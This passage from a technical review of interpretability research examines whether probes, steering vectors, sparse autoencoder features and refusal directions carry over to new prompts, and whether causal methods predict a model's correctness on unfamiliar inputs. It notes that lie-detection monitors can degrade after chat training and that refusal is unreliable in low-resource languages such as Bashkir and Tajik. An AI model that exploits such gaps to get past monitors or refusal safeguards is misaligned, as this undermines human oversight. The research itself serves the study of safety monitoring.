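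Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the result less surprising. If one probe separates true from false well there, another will do well to the extent that its scores agree with the first probe's. The measure also can't predict transfer to an unlabeled dataset, because it requires a probe trained on that dataset. The result does show that directions at right angles are weak evidence that two datasets have nothing in common, a caution that applies to the claims of Azizian and colleagues and to those about function vectors.

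Further training can change how directions relate to each other within one model family. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth reached an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A monitor built on a base model may therefore perform worse after chat training, even if the prompts stay the same.

### Reading a variable and steering with it

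Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues (2024) in which probes were accurate but steering along the same directions did not reliably change behaviour. More recent results depend on how much the new data differ from the old. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports that steering learned on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, also helped Llama 2 7B on two other sets of factual questions. The unsteered model scored 49.5 on one set and 61.2 on the other. An earlier steering method raised these scores to 56.5 and 66.5, and the paper's new method scored higher still on both. But all three datasets contain multiple-choice factual questions, so the test changes the source of the questions more than the task.

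The steering results for antonyms come from a harder test, in which the vector has to work in a different format or language. A function vector had the larger effect when the formats matched, as they usually do when researchers develop steering vectors. Researchers who choose the vector that scores best in development may therefore choose the one that transfers worse.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

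*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features often did worse than classifiers trained directly on the activations when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. The comparison used Gemma-2 9B and eight datasets, and the test prompts were changed by, for example, translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The classifiers trained on features might have been expected to do better, because a probe trained on activations can use anything that happens to predict the label, whereas a feature for a single concept should be active wherever the concept occurs.

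One dataset labels sentences by whether they contain the phrase "living room". A single feature, automatically described as mentions of living rooms, reached an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The description therefore holds for English but not for every language. Gemma may still represent living rooms in a way that works in both languages, either in another feature or in a direction that the autoencoder doesn't isolate.

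They also tested whether the classifiers failed because some of their features were irrelevant to the task, by having another language model rank eight features by relevance on three of the datasets. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the shifted prompts by 0.02 for living rooms and by 0.05 for a dataset about matching questions to answers, far less than the shift had lowered it. So the main problem seems to be that even the relevant features don't carry over.

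Some results for other languages are positive. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bricken and colleagues (2024) found that features for recognising text about bioweapons could transfer well to other languages in certain settings. Heindrich and colleagues studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from what the model has been given or knows. On the training dataset, the best features in Gemma 2 had an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes about 0.9. On four other datasets, neither was consistently better. Some features matched the probe on one dataset of similar questions, both methods did well on equations with missing values, and the probe did badly on questions about celebrities.

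Features that worked on three of the other datasets did exist, but a search on the original data didn't select them. Using several features at once raised accuracy on the original dataset without improving on the best single feature elsewhere. The usual procedure of picking the feature that best fits one dataset can therefore miss a feature that would have transferred. (As autoencoders trained from different seeds find different features, another autoencoder might also have given another answer.)

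Autoencoder features are less accurate than supervised probes even when the format and dataset stay the same. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested both on artificial activations whose true features are known. The best autoencoders detected those features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect, while the probes reached 0.974.

### Feature absorption

A feature can also miss instances of its concept within a single language and format. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) call one way this happens *feature absorption*, which results from the pressure to use few features at a time.

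Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for rooms in general and a narrower one for living rooms. Every living room is a room, so a faithful description of "living room" would need both. If $r$ is the direction for rooms and $l$ is the direction for whatever distinguishes living rooms from other rooms, the autoencoder has to reconstruct $r + l$. It can activate two features with directions $r$ and $l$, or it can give the narrower feature the direction $r + l$ and activate only that one. Both solutions reconstruct the input equally well, but the second activates one fewer feature. Under the second solution, the general feature is active on kitchens and bedrooms but not on living rooms.

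A researcher who looks at the examples on which the general feature is most active will see various rooms and label the feature "rooms". Those examples don't show that the feature fails to activate on living rooms, and a test set shows this only if it includes living rooms. The language model may still represent living rooms as rooms, since the exception lies in how the autoencoder divides up the activations. One way to check is to use a linear probe for the same concept. If the probe detects living rooms and the feature doesn't, the fault is likely to be in the feature.

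### Refusal across languages

Refusal should not depend on the user's language. Researchers estimate a refusal direction from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 14 languages and found that directions estimated in English, German, Chinese and Thai each control refusal in other languages too. They attribute this to the directions being roughly parallel. In some languages, the models separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly than in English, and so refused less consistently.

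The claim that refusal directions carry over between languages applies to languages in which the model already refuses reliably. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the tests to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5 14B. Refusal directions from English and Belarusian carried over broadly. Those from Bashkir and Tajik, in which the model seldom refuses, had no reliable effect in any language, including their own.

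The English direction did have an effect in Bashkir and Tajik, though a weaker one in some of the tests. So Qwen seems to have a refusal variable that matters in these languages too, and the search in Bashkir and Tajik didn't find it. This is plausible because if a model hardly ever refuses in a language, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests will mostly reflect other things, such as their topics.

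### Why a direction fails to carry over

The Bashkir and Tajik directions probably never represented refusal. Like the early-layer truth probe, which fails on negated statements, they happened to fit the data researchers used to choose them but failed on new prompts. Researchers can look for a better direction by training on several formats at once. Finding one would not prove that the model has one general variable, because the joint direction might be a sum of separate ones.

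A direction can also correctly represent a variable in one format and still fail in another, because the model encodes the variable differently there. In that case, interventions should work when each format has its own direction and fail when the direction comes from another format. Function vectors partly fit this description. They are effective when the formats match, but carry traces of their original format into prompts with a different one. An engineer could still use such a variable with a separate direction for each format, but would have to know which format a prompt belongs to.

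A third possibility is that the encoding stays the same while later layers use it differently. In that case, a probe would still work on the new prompts, but interventions along its direction would not. Gemma's multiple-choice questions with digits are probably an example, since the answer position computed on them could still determine the answer to a question with letters. The head-patching experiment may be another, since outputs from multiple-choice prompts helped on open-ended ones, but the reverse hardly helped. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model must also compare the options and find a label, so restoring the relation in a single head may not be enough.

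Transfer can fail even if the model encodes and uses each concept as before, because the new prompts combine familiar concepts in a new way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) traces this to models representing more concepts than they have dimensions. Suppose two concepts share one dimension, and the first adds 1 while the second subtracts 2. If the probe's training data never contain both at once, the possible values are 0, 1 and −2, and a probe with a threshold of 0.5 detects the first concept perfectly. When both are present, the value is −1 and the probe misses the first concept. The four values are all different, so the information is still there, but no single threshold can separate 1 and −1 from 0 and −2.

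The right fix depends on why a direction fails to carry over. If the direction was wrong to begin with, it has to be found again with better training data. If the variable is specific to one format, each format needs its own direction. If the model later uses the variable differently, the intervention has to be made somewhere else. Overlapping concepts need a nonlinear probe or a method that separates them first. Telling these causes apart requires labelled prompts from the new format, and often interventions on those prompts too, neither of which is available when a deployed monitor is applied to an unfamiliar format.

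## Predicting behaviour on new prompts from a variable already found

If a variable that researchers found on familiar prompts is real and general, it should help someone running a monitor predict which unfamiliar, unlabelled prompts the model will get right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They assume that a model that consistently succeeds at a task has a systematic way of solving it, so its answer to a new prompt is probably right if it handles that prompt in the same way.

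### Counterfactual simulation

The method starts from *verified* prompts, which the model answers correctly. Huang and colleagues use DAS on these prompts to find a subspace for a variable $V$ that earlier research had proposed. The rest of the activation vector is the background, $B$.

*Counterfactual simulation* takes the value of $V$ from the new prompt and inserts it into a run on a verified prompt. If the model computed $V$ in the usual way, the later layers should respond as the high-level model predicts. A single verified prompt may happen to help or hinder the swap, so the method averages over backgrounds:

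$$P(Y \mid V) = \sum_B P(Y \mid V, B)\,P(B \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y \mid V, B)\big]$$

The last step works because the experimenter picks the verified prompts without regard to the new one, so $B$ does not depend on $V$. With $k$ verified prompts, the estimate is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P\big(y_i \mid V = v(x),\, B = b_i\big)$$

where $v(x)$ is the value from the new prompt $x$, and $y_i$ is the answer that the high-level model predicts for verified prompt $i$ once $V$ has that value.

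Take the indirect object task, where $V$ is the position of the repeated name. In the new prompt, Li Bai and Du Fu are working at a shop and Du Fu gives a drink to someone. The model answers "Li Bai", as it should if it has marked the second name as repeated. Inserting its value of $V$ into three verified prompts might give these (invented) results:

| Verified prompt | Normal answer | Predicted answer after the swap | Probability of the predicted answer |
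|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John; John gives | Mary | Mary | 0.98 |
| Anna and Tom; Anna gives | Tom | Anna | 0.90 |
| Lucy and Paul; Lucy gives | Paul | Lucy | 0.85 |

The score is 0.91, so the method predicts that "Li Bai" is correct. If the new prompt had encoded the position only weakly, the probabilities might have been 0.96, 0.30 and 0.24, for a score of 0.50. The first verified prompt is a very weak test because its repeated name is already in second place, so the answer would stay "Mary" after almost any swap.

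The score also stays high when the model is firmly wrong. If it had clearly marked "Li Bai" as the repeated name and answered "Du Fu", the swaps would have reproduced that choice just as reliably. Huang and colleagues allow the expected value of $V$ to come either from the model's answer, as here, or from the new prompt. The second option would catch such mistakes, but it requires the true position of the repeated name, and anyone who knows that can check the answer without looking inside the model. A comparison with other predictors is therefore fair only under the first option.

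### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation needs $k$ extra runs for every new prompt. *Value probing* avoids them by training a linear classifier $\tau$ on the verified prompts to read the value of $V$ from its subspace. The score is the probability of the most likely value:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_i\, \tau(x)_i$$

Suppose "first" lies at −1 on a line and "second" at +1, and the classifier gives "second" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3z})$ at position $z$. A new prompt at $z = 1$ gets a probability of 0.95. One at $z = 0.2$ gets 0.65, so its answer is doubtful.

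Huang and colleagues suggest that confidence should also be low for activations outside the region that the known values occupy. But a linear classifier can give high scores there. At $z = 5$, far beyond anything in the verified set, the score is above 0.99.

### Five tasks, each changed in two ways

| Task | Variable | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price is within a range | Above the lower limit? Below the upper limit? | A lira sign for the dollar sign; typos |
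| Indirect object | Position of the repeated name | Names of ancient Chinese poets, in Chinese characters; a story followed by a question |
| Name a city's country | The country | Field labels in another language; two examples from the same country |
| MMLU exam questions | Position of the chosen option | "Alfa, Bravo, Charlie, Delta" for A to D; a fifth option, "The correct answer is A" |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a reworded request |

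In the last task, the system prompt tells Llama to pretend not to know the books, and the user asks which book a passage comes from. Naming the book counts as a wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues chose changes to the prompt that lower accuracy but should not alter how one solves the task. Accuracy fell by as little as one percentage point for the longer passages and by as much as 27 for the story. The story is a doubtful case because it also changes the question, from which name is not repeated to who probably receives the object.

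The two new methods were compared with two kinds of baseline. A *confidence score* is the probability that Llama assigns to its own output. A *correctness probe* is a linear classifier trained to separate activations that lead to right answers from those that lead to wrong ones, usually at the last token of the prompt. Unlike the new methods, the probe needs examples of wrong answers.

The measure is again the AUC (in full, AUC-ROC), this time for ranking right answers above wrong ones. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer wins in five of the six pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.83. These are the results for seven of the ten changes, with the best of four confidence scores in each row:

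| Change | Confidence score | Probe at the last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Countries: labels in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Countries: examples from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MMLU: fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
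| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, but its results depend on how one scores the output. With the lira sign, it reached 0.86 when Huang and colleagues extracted the "yes" or "no" from Llama's reply, and only 0.62 when they used the probabilities of the first tokens.

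Huang and colleagues' headline result is that counterfactual simulation improves average AUC-ROC by 13.84% "over prior baselines". This measures how well a method ranks Llama's answers, not how many questions Llama answered correctly. They don't specify which baseline they mean, or whether the gain is in points or relative to the baseline's score. The strongest single baseline, a confidence score based on the first tokens, averages 0.72 over the ten changes, so a gain of 13.84 points would put counterfactual simulation at 0.86. The gain would shrink to about 6 points against the best baseline for each change, which can only be chosen in hindsight and averages 0.80.

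The country task shows most clearly when counterfactual simulation is worth the effort. With two example cities from Vietnam in the prompt, Llama named 89% of countries correctly, and counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score both reached 0.93. With two cities from Suriname, Llama's accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

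Some of the benefit comes from probing the right token. On the price, name and country tasks, the variable is at a token before the last one. Moving the ordinary correctness probe to that token raised its average over the six changes from 0.70 to 0.81, with no intervention at prediction time.

### Where the methods did worse

On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation scored lower than a baseline on three of the five tasks. It scored 0.91 on prices against the probe's 0.96, 0.92 on Harry Potter against the probe's 0.94, and 0.79 on MMLU against the confidence score's 0.81. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

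Huang and colleagues attribute the MMLU result to having identified only part of the mechanism. Questions on law and algebra share little except their multiple-choice format, so the high-level model includes the position of the option that Llama chooses but not how Llama chooses it. The position variable therefore doesn't distinguish firm wrong choices from firm right ones. This fits Muratore and Mathis's finding that the corresponding subspace in Gemma held the option the model favoured, whether or not it was correct.

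A high IIA doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Across the subspaces that Huang and colleagues tested on familiar prompts, AUC-ROC generally rose with IIA, but this no longer held as IIA approached 100%. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think Llama computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is right.

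### Judging code in another language

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to a harder problem, predicting whether a model has judged its own program correctly without running any tests. The model writes a program, then answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the program is correct. They used DAS to find a subspace that controls this answer. For counterfactual simulation, they inserted each new value of that subspace into 16 verified runs.

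When trained on one programming language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested on another, value probing worked best for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Its AUC-ROC was on average 0.09 higher than that of the confidence score and 0.04 higher than that of the best predictor that used no causal method. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, no method was clearly best. No predictor of verdicts transferred reliably between LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call software libraries.

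This is partial support at best, because the advantage held for only one model and one kind of shift, and only with value probing, which was usually the weaker method in the earlier study. Campos and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the learned subspace, not from the intervention at prediction time.

They also tried to predict whether the program itself was correct. These predictors transferred better between benchmarks, but largely because they detected problems the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking several solutions to the same problem.

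### What a good prediction supports

Successful prediction is evidence that a subspace contains something relevant to the model's success, especially if a random subspace of the same size predicts less well. It doesn't show that only that subspace does, because two subspaces that hold copies of a variable, or different mixtures of it with something else, could rank the answers identically.

A high AUC-ROC also does not show that the encoding is unchanged, because AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that every right answer in a new format scores 0.40 and every wrong one scores 0.20. The AUC-ROC is a perfect 1, yet even for the right answers the inserted value usually fails to produce the predicted result. The average score on correctly answered new prompts would be better evidence. If it is as high as on familiar prompts, the later layers can use the new values in old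 contexts, which requires compatible encodings.

A spurious mapping could also predict well. The false variable that made a sentence's topic control Llama's judgement of its sentiment could do so if misspellings make both topic and sentiment harder to recognise. A value probe for topic would then lose confidence on the sentences whose sentiment Llama gets wrong. Counterfactual simulation is more likely to rule out such a mapping, because the inserted value has to reproduce the model's own answer, and topic would often give a different one. But it would not rule out a mapping that reads the right distinction and writes it along a path the model never uses, which may have happened with the carry in Llama.

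Non-causal features can also help with prediction. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets under an ambiguous rule, and could predict from observations, without interventions, how the models would generalise. Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied ordinary prediction problems outside language modelling and found that predictors using all available features were more accurate in new domains than those using only causes of the outcome. These are causes in the world, not steps in a model's computation, so the result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, but it is evidence against assuming that features are robust because they are causal.

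A stricter baseline is a capable language model that reads only the prompt and the answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents could use tools that read the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder, but they predicted no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible, but almost never the causal link between them.

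Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of these behaviours were simple. Their tools also did not locate and swap a variable, as counterfactual simulation does. Anyone can check the answer to an indirect object prompt by reading the prompt, even when a subspace predicts that answer well. Internal predictors are most useful where a reader can't easily check the answer, as with exam questions and code, but the gains there have so far been small or inconsistent.

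### Agents that cope with every change

Huang and colleagues mention a common assumption in the field that a model generalises if and only if it has a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. This theorem may seem to prove half of the assumption, that a model which generalises must have such a mechanism.

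The environment in the theorem is a set of variables with causal links and probabilities. The agent observes some of them, makes one decision that doesn't affect the environment, and receives a payoff. Its *regret*, $\delta$, is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. Each change is an intervention on a single variable, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred.

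In almost all such environments where the best decision depends on the probabilities, the optimal decisions under all these changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the payoff. If regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent earns a point for carrying an umbrella when it rains or leaving it at home when it doesn't, and the chance of rain is 80%. Someone tells the agent that a machine will prevent any rain with probability $q$. The chance of rain is then $0.8(1-q)$, and carrying the umbrella is worthwhile while this exceeds 0.5, so an optimal agent stops carrying it at $q = 0.375$. An observer who sees only that switch can recover the original chance of rain:

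$$\frac{0.5}{1 - 0.375} = 0.8$$

With more variables, switching points of this kind also reveal which variables affect which.

The observer never looks inside the agent. A table with the single entry "carry the umbrella if $q$ is below 0.375" would pass, although no part of it represents rain. So Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, regardless of the agent's architecture. This equivalence doesn't imply that some activation holds the value of a variable, or that changing the activation would change the decision as the causal model predicts.

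The theorem also concerns variables in the environment, such as rain or a disease, whereas the carry and the position of a repeated name are steps in solving a task. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible under interventions on every variable in the environment. That is a strong assumption for a model like Llama, whose accuracy on the indirect object task fell from 98% to 71% with one change of wording. Richens and Everitt expect less robust agents to have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove it.

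As evidence about components, they cite a study of a GPT model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a linear representation of the board in the model's activations. When the researchers changed this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board positions outside the training distribution. That evidence comes from interventions on the network, which the theorem doesn't involve.
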